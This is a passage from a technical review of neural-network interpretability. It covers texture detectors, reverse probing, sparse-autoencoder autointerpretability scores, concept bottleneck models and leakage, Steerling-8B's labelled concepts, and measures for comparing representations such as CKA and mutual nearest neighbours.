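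Some of the texture detectors may be mislabelled. To check the automatic labels, Zhou and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated a unit, together with a label, and asked whether the label fitted. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, automatic object labels received 75% of the votes on average, but automatic texture labels received only 39%. Labels written by people received 90% for objects and 96% for textures. In an earlier layer, the program labelled one unit "chequered", a texture, while people said it detected windows. If such errors are also common in self-supervised networks, some of their "texture" units may respond to objects or parts.

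The comparison also dates from 2017, when features from self-supervised networks were much worse than supervised ones for classifying images. These networks may have had few object detectors because they had learned little about objects. Later methods such as DINO closed most of the gap in classification, but we can't tell from the 2017 counts whether they also closed the gap in readable units.

Other training choices also changed the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, a common technique that standardises activations during training, lowered the number considerably but raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%. A comparison of supervised and self-supervised networks therefore has to keep such choices fixed.

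### What rotating a layer does to its units

A network can encode a concept without having a unit for it, so a low count of detectors might mean only that the concepts lie along other directions. Zhou and colleagues tested how much the choice of directions matters by applying a random rotation Q to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Each new unit was a weighted combination of the old ones, so the rotation mixed concepts that had separate units, as with size and brightness in the heron example.

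The rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors than the original, and smaller rotations removed fewer. If readable concepts lay along any typical direction, the two layers should have had about the same number, so training had apparently aligned many concepts with single units.

The rotation doesn't remove any information. If g is the rest of the network and f(x) is the original vector, then

g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x)),

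so a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers. The researchers also retrained the later layers of a similar network, which had started at 50.3% accuracy, on rotated and unrotated vectors. They reached 51.7% and 51.9%. Two networks can therefore classify equally well even though one has far fewer readable units.

This limits what the counts can show about self-supervised training. A network with few detectors might encode few of the concepts, or it might encode them in directions that don't line up with any single unit. A probe or a sparse autoencoder could find those directions but couldn't restore missing information. DINOv2 may be an example of the second case, since the close matches to WordNet that Olson and colleagues found were all autoencoder latents rather than single units.

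### Predicting the cluster from the concepts

To avoid depending on single units, researchers can divide the vectors into clusters and test whether labelled concepts can explain the clusters. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) does this with a reverse probe. An ordinary probe predicts a concept from an image's vector, whereas a reverse probe predicts the vector's cluster from a list of the concepts in the image.

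Their example shows why the direction matters. Suppose a network has seen red and blue squares and circles, and places them in four tight clusters:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | red squares | blue squares |
| Bottom | blue circles | red circles |

A horizontal line separates squares from circles, but no straight line separates red from blue. The network therefore doesn't encode "red" as a direction, and a linear probe for it fails, even though each cluster has an obvious name. The reverse probe succeeds because it can score each cluster by adding 1 for each property that matches the image and subtracting 1 for each that doesn't. For a red square, the correct cluster scores 2 and the others score 0 or −2.

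Laina and colleagues measure success by mutual information, the amount that knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the cluster:

I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts).

With four equally common clusters, H(cluster) is 2 bits. If the list includes both colour and shape, no uncertainty remains and I is 2 bits. If it includes only shape, 1 bit remains and I is 1 bit, so the result depends on the list as well as the network. In practice, the researchers estimate the remaining uncertainty from the probe's errors on images it wasn't trained on, and normalise the score so that 100 means perfect prediction.

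They applied this to many networks, dividing each one's vectors for ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters. The list of concepts combined ImageNet's own labels with the outputs of other trained models, which recognised objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic styles. Among ResNet-50 networks, a supervised one scored 83.2 and the best self-supervised one scored 71.5. A supervised vision transformer scored 94.4, and one trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, scored 81.5.

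Among the self-supervised networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet usually scored higher on the reverse probe. On ResNet-50, though, DINO was more accurate than OBoW with a linear classifier (75.3% against 73.8%) but scored lower on the reverse probe (68.7 against 71.5). Methods that cluster images during training generally scored higher than others of similar accuracy. Laina and colleagues argue that their own use of k-means clustering doesn't explain this, partly because MoCo-v3, a contrastive method, also ranked near the top.

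### The labels were in both the training and the test

The gap between supervised and self-supervised networks is hard to interpret, because the supervised networks were trained on ImageNet's labels and the reverse probe received those same labels as input. In the extreme case of neural collapse, training would move all the images of each class to a single point, and k-means could place one of its 1,000 centres on each of the 1,000 points. The class label alone would then identify the cluster, and the network would score 100 even if its vectors contained nothing about colour, pose or background.

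The test also used ImageNet's training photographs, on which a supervised network is most likely to have collapsed. The supervised transformer's 94.4 may therefore partly reflect how completely it had learned to sort those photographs by label.

The size of this effect is unknown. Laina and colleagues ran one set of probes without ImageNet's labels, but only on self-supervised networks. OBoW scored 64.8 on ImageNet in that setting, compared with 71.5 when the probe had the labels. A supervised network would probably lose more, since its clusters should follow the labels more closely. Another experiment used photographs of places with that collection's own labels, but it also left out supervised networks. Measuring the effect would require testing both kinds of network on photographs that neither had seen, with a vocabulary that excludes the training labels.

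The advantage is still meaningful despite the confound. "Heron" and "truck" are concepts people use, so someone who wants to know whether a network's groups match familiar object names has good reason to prefer the supervised network. But the result doesn't show that supervised training makes other properties, such as the scene or the lighting, easier to read.

Self-supervised networks form some groups around those other properties. In MoCo-v2, images of French horns with and without players fall into different clusters. ImageNet gives both the same label, so the probe could distinguish these clusters only after the researchers added "person" and related concepts. Other clusters separated flying birds from perched ones, and whole fruit from cut fruit.

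These extra concepts explained less in stronger networks. Adding scene labels to ImageNet's labels raised the score by 2.9 points for the first version of MoCo but by 0.3 for the third. Adding textures raised it by 1.0 point for the first version and not at all for the third. This is some evidence that the abundance of texture detectors in 2017 came from early self-supervised methods rather than from training without labels in general. It also means that the best self-supervised networks had come to group ImageNet's images, which were collected by class, roughly as the labels do.

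### Predicting how active a feature will be

The strictest test is whether a description predicts a feature's activation on new images. The automated naming scores for language models come from tests of this kind. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the method to images and called the result the autointerpretability score. It has five steps:

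1. Train a sparse autoencoder on an image encoder's patch vectors.
2. Cut each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares and have a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each one.
3. Take the ten images that activate a latent most. Give a language model the captions from five of them, with the latent's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the latent responds to.
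4. Give a language model that answer, along with captions from the other five images and five random ones, and have it predict the activation in all 160 squares.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation. Because the score is a correlation, predictions can be too high overall and still score well. For example, for a latent described as "green vegetation", the language model predicted activations of 8 or 9 in several squares where the true value was 5. The latent still scored 0.76, because the predictions were high and low in mostly the right places.

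To check the method, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions. The average score dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what the squares show. They also asked people to describe two latents and predict their activations on a simpler scale. The 16 participants whose answers they kept averaged 0.51 for a latent that responds to branches and 0.63 for one that responds to water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Images that were easier for the people also tended to be easier for the model, with a correlation of 0.62, but the correlation is based on only 14 images and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

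### DINOv2 against a vision transformer

Chiaburu and colleagues mainly compared measures of interpretability, but their results also let us compare encoders. They tested DINOv2 and a standard vision transformer (ViT) with three kinds of autoencoder on three image collections, nine settings in all. DINOv2 had the higher autointerpretability score in eight settings, and the ViT was ahead by 0.007 in the ninth.

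The study also includes a monosemanticity score, which is meant to show whether the images that activate a latent are alike. For n images, it is

MS = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠l} aᵢ aₗ Sᵢₗ,

where aᵢ is the latent's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Sᵢₗ is the similarity that another encoder gives to images i and l. The ViT scored higher on this measure in all nine settings. The table averages each score over the three collections. Matching pursuit is the method that Costa and colleagues proposed, which picks one direction at a time.

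| Autoencoder | Share of latents active | Autointerpretability: DINOv2 | Autointerpretability: ViT | Monosemanticity: DINOv2 | Monosemanticity: ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.023 | 0.090 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

DINOv2 does better on one score and the ViT on the other, but the ViT's higher monosemanticity is weak evidence that its latents are easier to read. Chiaburu and colleagues computed the similarities S with the ViT for DINOv2's latents, but with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text, for the ViT's. If SigLIP gives most pairs of photographs a higher similarity than the ViT does, the ViT's latents score higher whatever they respond to.

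The results show signs of this. With ReLU autoencoders, DINOv2's score fell from 0.050 on a collection of bird photographs to 0.006 on a varied sample of ImageNet, as expected when the photographs have less in common. The ViT's score fell only from 0.106 to 0.081, probably because SigLIP treats even unrelated photographs as fairly similar.

A second problem is that the formula favours latents that are active often, because it divides by the total number of pairs of images, however few of them activate the latent. Suppose a latent is fully active on 100 heron photographs out of 1,000, and their average similarity is 0.9. Its score is 100 × 99 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 999), or about 0.009. A latent that is fully active on all 1,000 photographs, with an average similarity of 0.3, scores 0.3. The second latent distinguishes nothing but scores more than 30 times as high. In the table, the score falls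 as the share of active latents falls for both encoders, which fits this pattern.

The autointerpretability score comes from the same procedure for both encoders, so its result deserves more weight, but it doesn't isolate the effect of supervision. Chiaburu and colleagues cite the paper that introduced the ViT but don't specify which trained version they used. The main models in that paper learned from class labels, so this one probably did too. Although the dictionaries were the same size, the score could also be affected by the encoders' different training photographs or by the length of their vectors, which had 384 coordinates for DINOv2 and 768 for the ViT.

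The captions may also favour one encoder. Each caption covers a sixteenth of the picture and describes texture, shapes and colours. A latent that responds to local texture is easy to predict from such captions, while one that responds to a whole animal may not be. If DINOv2 has more latents of the first kind, it would score higher without being easier to read in general. One could test this with captions that name objects, or with a model that takes the squares themselves as input.

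The choice of autoencoder affected the scores more than the choice of encoder did. For the ViT, the average score was 0.04 with TopK and 0.36 with matching pursuit, while the largest gap between the two encoders with the same autoencoder was about 0.10. The TopK autoencoders let 20% of their latents be active at once, far more than the matching pursuit ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method either. It still suggests that someone who wants to predict a network's features may gain more from a better autoencoder than from a network trained without labels.

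## Labelling the concepts themselves

With probes, clusters and sparse autoencoders, people look for concepts after training. They can also choose the concepts beforehand and label the training images with them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained image models this way. One part of the model, g, turns an image x into k scores, one for each named concept. A second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

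ŷ = f(g(x)).

In one of the two tasks, the concepts were 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the answer was one of 200 species. In the other, the concepts were ten features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and the answer was a grade for the severity of osteoarthritis.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's scores only once the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

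L_answer + λ Σⱼ L_concept,j,

where L_concept,j is the error on concept j and λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is small, the model can change what its scores encode whenever that improves the answer.

### Accuracy and the price of the labels

The table gives the errors on new images. The X-ray column is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Error in X-ray grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
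|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The bottleneck added no error on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten features to decide the grade. On the birds, it added between 2.4 and 6.8 points of error. However, its scores matched the attributes much better than those of a probe on an ordinary network. These results are for small networks from 2020, so the sizes of the gaps may be different for current networks.

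The labels are expensive. Ten features for each of 36,369 X-rays come to about 364,000 judgements by radiologists. They can also replace some images, since a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the bottleneck's excess error, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

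((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

as the training set grows. Here d is the number of input coordinates, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise in the answers and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 coordinates, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, the bound rises to about 0.5.

The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow black-winged. An image's attribute labels therefore depend only on its species. A model could score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak, and the 3% error rates don't rule this out.

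A test with altered backgrounds gives better evidence that the attribute labels changed what the models learned. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one kind of place in training and to a different kind in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against several backgrounds during training, which made the background a poor guide to the attribute.

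### Correcting a concept by hand

A bottleneck lets a person correct the model's score for one concept. If a radiologist thinks an apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the datasets' labels. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten scores with their true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes.

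Corrections worked best after independent training, because f had learned from true labels. They failed in one joint model, trained on X-rays with λ = 0.01, whose error rose slightly when it received the true values. In that model, f relied on scores that no longer matched their names well.

### How a score can carry more than its name

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose half the birds in each of two finch species have red wings. In photographs that hide the wings, the best possible score for "red wing" is 0.5. A jointly trained model could instead recognise the species by the beak and encode it in the score, giving 0.51 to one species and 0.49 to the other.

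The answer layer can decode this by subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by 1,000, which gives +10 or −10. The logistic function turns that into a probability of 0.99995 for the correct species. The loss on the answer drops from 0.693 to almost zero, while the average loss on the concept rises only from 0.6931 to 0.6933. The code therefore lowers the joint training loss on these photographs unless λ is above about 3,500. Koh and colleagues set λ to 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

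Concept accuracy would not reveal the problem, since any guess about a hidden wing is right half the time. Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.52 and 0.54, but not between 0.49 and 0.51, which round to different answers. Correcting a score by hand would make things worse. If someone who knows that the bird has red wings sets the score to 1, the answer layer predicts the first species with certainty, even though wing colour is unrelated to species.

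The bird results fit this account. Joint training had a species error 4.4 points lower than sequential training, but its attribute error was only 0.3 points lower. Leakage is a likely reason for the larger gap in species error, although the slightly better attributes may have contributed. The X-ray model that got worse when corrected is more direct evidence that scores can fail to match their names, but it doesn't show what the scores encoded instead. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which trained similar models on the same two tasks, cautions that its results depend heavily on λ.

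Independent training is the simplest fix. The answer layer never learns to decode small differences between scores, and training doesn't reward g for producing them. On the birds, the error was 24.0% instead of 19.9%.

### Whether a person's name fits the machine's concept

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that concept labels can't prevent leakage and that concept accuracy is not enough to detect it. They propose a stricter test, based on interventions. Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the factors behind an image, such as wing colour and beak shape, and let Mⱼ be one of the machine's scores. The influence of the other factors on Mⱼ when Gᵢ is fixed is

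E_{gᵢ} max_{g₋ᵢ} d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ, G₋ᵢ = g₋ᵢ)) ),

where "do" means setting a factor by intervention, G₋ᵢ stands for all the factors except Gᵢ, and d measures the difference between two distributions. The quantity is zero if nothing else affects the score once Gᵢ is fixed. In a disentangled representation, every score has a factor for which this holds.

The finches' "red wing" score fails the test because it follows wing colour where the wings are visible and beak shape where they aren't, so it can still change with one factor when the other is fixed. Marconato and colleagues prove in general that leakage is a lack of disentanglement.

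A disentangled score can still have the wrong name. If the "red wing" score responded only to beak shape, holding the beak shape constant would hold the score constant, but the label would mislead anyone who trusted it. Marconato and colleagues therefore require alignment, a stronger property that connects the machine's representation to a particular person's concepts. They describe it through a name-transfer game, which is about whether people can apply their own names to what the machine has learned. Alignment can differ from person to person. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient, and annotators may have used a familiar word differently from the person who later reads it.

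This is a better definition of success than concept accuracy, but it is harder to apply. Nobody can change a bird's beak in a real photograph and leave everything else the same, so a test needs edited or computer-generated images. The image pairs that Klotz and colleagues made, which differ in one attribute, are an approximation.

### Dictionaries with the entries decided in advance

Labels can also guide a sparse autoencoder. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) tried this on the vectors that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes from written prompts. They wrote roughly 1,500 prompts using a list of concepts such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "gun", so they knew which concepts each prompt contained without paying annotators.

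Each concept has its own block of ten coordinates in the dictionary. The block is zero for prompts without the concept and has the same ten learned values for every prompt with it. Training adjusts these values, Y, and a decoder, W, to minimise

‖X − W σ(Y)‖,

where X contains the prompts' vectors and σ is a function such as ReLU. There is no sparsity penalty, because the labels already determine which entries are zero.

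To test the result, El Harzli and colleagues replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair. They chose scenes that the training prompts had never paired with a blond, blue-eyed character. They inspected just over 50 images by eye, and the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them. Other parts of the picture sometimes changed too, and the researchers concede that hair colour may be an easy case.

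The design rules out the finches' code, since a block can't have slightly different values for different prompts. But a block can still absorb a neighbouring concept. If every training prompt with a gun also had a horse, the "gun" block could encode part of the horse. The method is also better suited to editing than to reading. A version with an encoder can process a new vector, but it uses a mask specifying which concepts are present, so someone has to know them already.

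### A language model trained on labelled concepts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 labelled concepts. Nearly all the labelling was automated. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, a program clustered the tags, and a language model named the clusters. After filtering and merging the clusters, the company trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages.

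Nine annotators checked a sample of 100 concepts, seeing the words most strongly associated with each concept but not its name. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that the words were incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, annotators rated the machine's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators. The machine's names therefore summarise the word lists well, but the model's scores could still depend on something else.

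One reason is that each label applies to a whole passage. Training computes the probability that concept c occurs somewhere in the passage as

1 − Πₜ (1 − k_c,t),

where k_c,t is the concept's score at token t. In a passage of 150 tokens, a score of 0.95 on the one relevant word gives a probability of 0.95. So does a score of 0.02 on every token, and this part of the loss can't tell the two apart. Guide Labs later added a short phase of training with labels for individual tokens.

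To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's concept scores with the labels for part of the training. To test this in a smaller model, a language model rated how well each concept's most favoured output words matched its name. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 when the labels were used at least half the time, and 2.6 when they were phased out completely. This is useful evidence that the replacement helps, but the rating would miss extra information in a score that still favours the right words. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

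### How much of the output passes through named concepts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the design as one that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". This overstates what the model does. Just before the output, Steerling-8B splits its vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The part k̂ is a weighted sum of the directions for labelled concepts, û is a similar sum for another 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. Each possible next word has a row W_y in the output layer, so its score is exactly k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

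The company reports a "concept contribution" of 87.6%, computed as

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

and averaged over predictions. This adds labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so the share of the labelled ones alone could be much smaller. The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the three terms are 3, −3 and 1, the concept contribution is 86%, although the concepts cancel out and the remainder supplies the entire score. The measure also covers only the last step, after 32 layers of ordinary computation. Guide Labs says explicitly that it does not claim the whole model is understandable.

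A forum post about *Steerling-8B* argues that training towards labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this objection, because changing k̂ changes the output by a known amount, but the change may not match the concept's name. After the main training run, the model responded poorly when Guide Labs strengthened less common concepts, and about a third of these never became active at any strength. Further training raised the average results to about the level that plain prompting had achieved with the earlier version.

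Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size, each trained with at least twice as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. These models also differ from Steerling-8B in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

### Concepts missing from the list

If two species share all 112 attributes, an answer layer that receives only correct yes-or-no values can't tell them apart. Designers can accept the errors or let the attribute scores carry information beyond the attributes themselves. They can also add a direct path from the image to the answer, but Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a concept then no longer has a clear meaning, because the direct path may encode the same concept.

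Guide Labs closed that path in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters by removing ε. This raised the concept contribution to 100% by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The company kept ε, even though the model could already form three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one.

Some concepts that the labels miss are easy to understand once someone finds them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports unlabelled concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken characters, and the word "you" across six languages. The labelled concepts mostly cover the topics of passages, which may be why they didn't include these.

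## Comparing the features of two systems

Guide Labs can name many of Steerling-8B's concepts because it supplied their labels. Two networks trained separately usually don't share a set of labeled concepts, and their units don't correspond. The twelfth unit might respond to feathers in one network and to brick walls in the other. To find out whether supervision changes the features a network forms, researchers need ways to compare representations without matching them unit by unit.

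Researchers comparing two networks have to decide what counts as a match. The networks might place the same inputs at the same relative distances, or agree only on which inputs are close together. A layer from one network might work in place of a layer from the other. The dictionaries learned from each network's vectors might contain the same entries. Each kind of match has its own measure, and these measures often disagree.

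### Geometry

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common measure of shared geometry. For n inputs, researchers subtract each network's average vector and then compute a table of dot products, K, whose entry in row i and column j is f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ). For networks A and B,

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Both tables have n rows and n columns, so the networks can have different numbers of units. Rotating or rescaling a network's vectors leaves CKA unchanged.

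A high or low CKA says little about how much information two networks share. Suppose four photographs of a heron combine two sizes with two levels of brightness, and network A gives them the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Network B has the same vectors, except that it multiplies brightness by a. Then

CKA = (1 + a²) / √(2(1 + a⁴)).

CKA is 0.71 when a is 0 and B has lost brightness completely, and it is still only 0.71 when a is 10 and B has kept all the information.

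### Nearest neighbours

Under a looser standard, only the identity of the closest inputs matters. Researchers list the k nearest neighbours of each input in each network and compute the share that the two lists have in common. If a heron photograph has the neighbours {a, b, c} in one network and {a, b, d} in the other, the overlap is 2/3. The score for the whole collection, often called mutual nearest neighbours, is the average

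(1/(nk)) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where N_A(i) is the set of input i's neighbours in network A.

If the two networks were unrelated and each chose three neighbours from 1,000 candidates, each neighbour on one list would have a 3 in 1,000 chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap would be 0.003. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that the expected overlap by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours in a set of n items, where an item can't be its own neighbour. An overlap of 0.05 can therefore be far above chance even though 95% of the neighbours differ.

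Changing a network's distances doesn't affect this score if their order stays the same, but changing the number of inputs does. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared image models with language models given the images' captions, using ten neighbours. As the collection grew from 256 images to 16,384, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the input, so the networks have to match on finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance.

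### Interchangeable layers

Stitching tests whether one network can use what another has computed. Researchers take the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, freeze both, and train a small connecting layer between them. If the combined network does about as well as B, the vectors from A's early layers contain what B's late layers need, in a form the connecting layer can translate.

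In the brightness example, the connecting layer could divide by 10, so the stretched network would pass the test even though CKA suggests it would probably fail. The network without brightness would fail if B's later layers needed brightness. Success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other, because A's vectors may contain much that B's lack. The connecting layer also has to be simple, because a powerful one, like a powerful probe, could compute the missing features itself.

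### Dictionary entries

A crosscoder gives the most detailed comparison because it learns one dictionary for two models, so researchers can check whether each latent has a direction in both. They can also train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and match the latents, but a failure to match is hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that even two autoencoders trained on the same layer of one model can differ in most of their latents, so two models could encode the same features and still have few matching latents.

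In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) avoid this problem by comparing how the sparse activations arrange the inputs, which doesn't require matching individual latents. But the result doesn't identify which features the models share.

### Image networks with and without labels

One way to compare networks is to look at their mistakes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, tested 24 supervised image networks and eight contrastive ones on pictures that people had also classified. The pictures included silhouettes, edge drawings, and shapes filled with the wrong texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. They measured error consistency,

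κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two systems agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5.

A supervised and a contrastive network made errors on the same images about as consistently as two networks of the same type did, and much more consistently than a network and a person. Two people had an average κ, which measures this consistency, of 0.32. Most contrastive networks also relied on texture more than shape, as supervised ones do. When the pictures had heavy noise, the supervised ResNet-50 answered "knife" for almost all of them, and three contrastive networks answered "clock".

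Given these results, class labels probably didn't cause the networks' shared behavior. But all the networks were also convolutional, and even the contrastive ones needed a final classifier trained on labels to assign images to classes. SimCLR was a partial exception, with better results on several kinds of distortion and a weaker texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues couldn't tell whether its objective or its image alterations were responsible.

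Two networks can also fail on the same picture for different reasons, so researchers have compared their layers directly. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) used CKA and found that SimCLR's intermediate layers resembled those of a supervised network, but the last few layers diverged. SimCLR's last layers became less sensitive to alterations of the image, while the supervised network's aligned with the classes. Kornblith and colleagues had also found that changing the loss mostly changed the last layers.

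Stitching showed a closer match. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), a SimCLR network and a supervised one, both trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, could be stitched together in either order with no difference in performance. By CKA, the same two networks differed more than two networks that started from different random weights. Both results can be correct if, as in the brightness example, the networks encode the same information but weight it differently.

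Self-supervised methods may also resemble one another more than early comparisons suggested. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* reported low CKA between them, but *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) found that CKA was about as high between methods as between two runs of the same method. It also reports that the original SimCLR did clearly worse than the others in a nearest-neighbour test until the researchers tuned it, so uneven tuning might explain some of the earlier differences.

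More recently, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, froze several image encoders, including DINOv2, a masked autoencoder, a model trained on images with text, and a small ResNet. On top of each encoder, they trained a network with the same design to predict what would happen next in a simulated environment, such as a maze or a rope that a robot moves. They then compared the other networks' neighbours with those of the network trained on the smallest DINOv2.

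At first, the new networks usually agreed less than their encoders did. Over ten passes through the data, those built on transformer encoders generally became more alike, while the one built on the ResNet still agreed with the others about as little as it had at the start. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to architecture. But the ResNet version may have learned less, since it was much worse at most of the tasks. It succeeded at one task 26% of the time, compared with 68–90% for the others.

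### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that such similarities are part of a general trend. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects, with photographs and sentences as the shadows. The proposal resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but concerns whole representations rather than individual concepts.

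Two of their explanations apply to any training objective. Fewer representations suit a network that has to solve more tasks, and large networks may tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further. If this is right, the kind of supervision should matter less as models improve.

Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures. The researchers ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, then checked whether each picture had the same ten nearest neighbours as its caption. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Better language models matched vision models more closely.

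### Calibrating the scores

Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons why larger models can appear more similar than they are. One is width. Unrelated networks don't have a CKA of zero, because a table of dot products always has some accidental resemblance to another. The expected value for randomly paired inputs is

√(p_A p_B) / (n − 1),

where p is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, the expected CKA is 0.05 if both effective dimensions are 50, and 0.49 if both are 500. The other reason is depth. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest of their scores will tend to be higher by chance.

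To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recompute the highest score, and repeat this many times. They take a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and calculate

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the original score. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.09, so the large models are now the less similar pair.

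Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for mutual neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

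Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. When researchers shuffle the captions, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which need not be the layers that really match. If that dimension grows quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the true similarity. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead used a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families tested.

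This is a good reason to treat convergence in geometry as an open question, but it isn't strong evidence for convergence. Two of the four model families had only three sizes each. The direction of the trends could also depend on how the researchers prepared the vectors. For the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, using a simpler normalisation changed the correlation with size from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual neighbours. So even the evidence from neighbours is less secure than the calibrated results suggest.

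### Untrained models score higher

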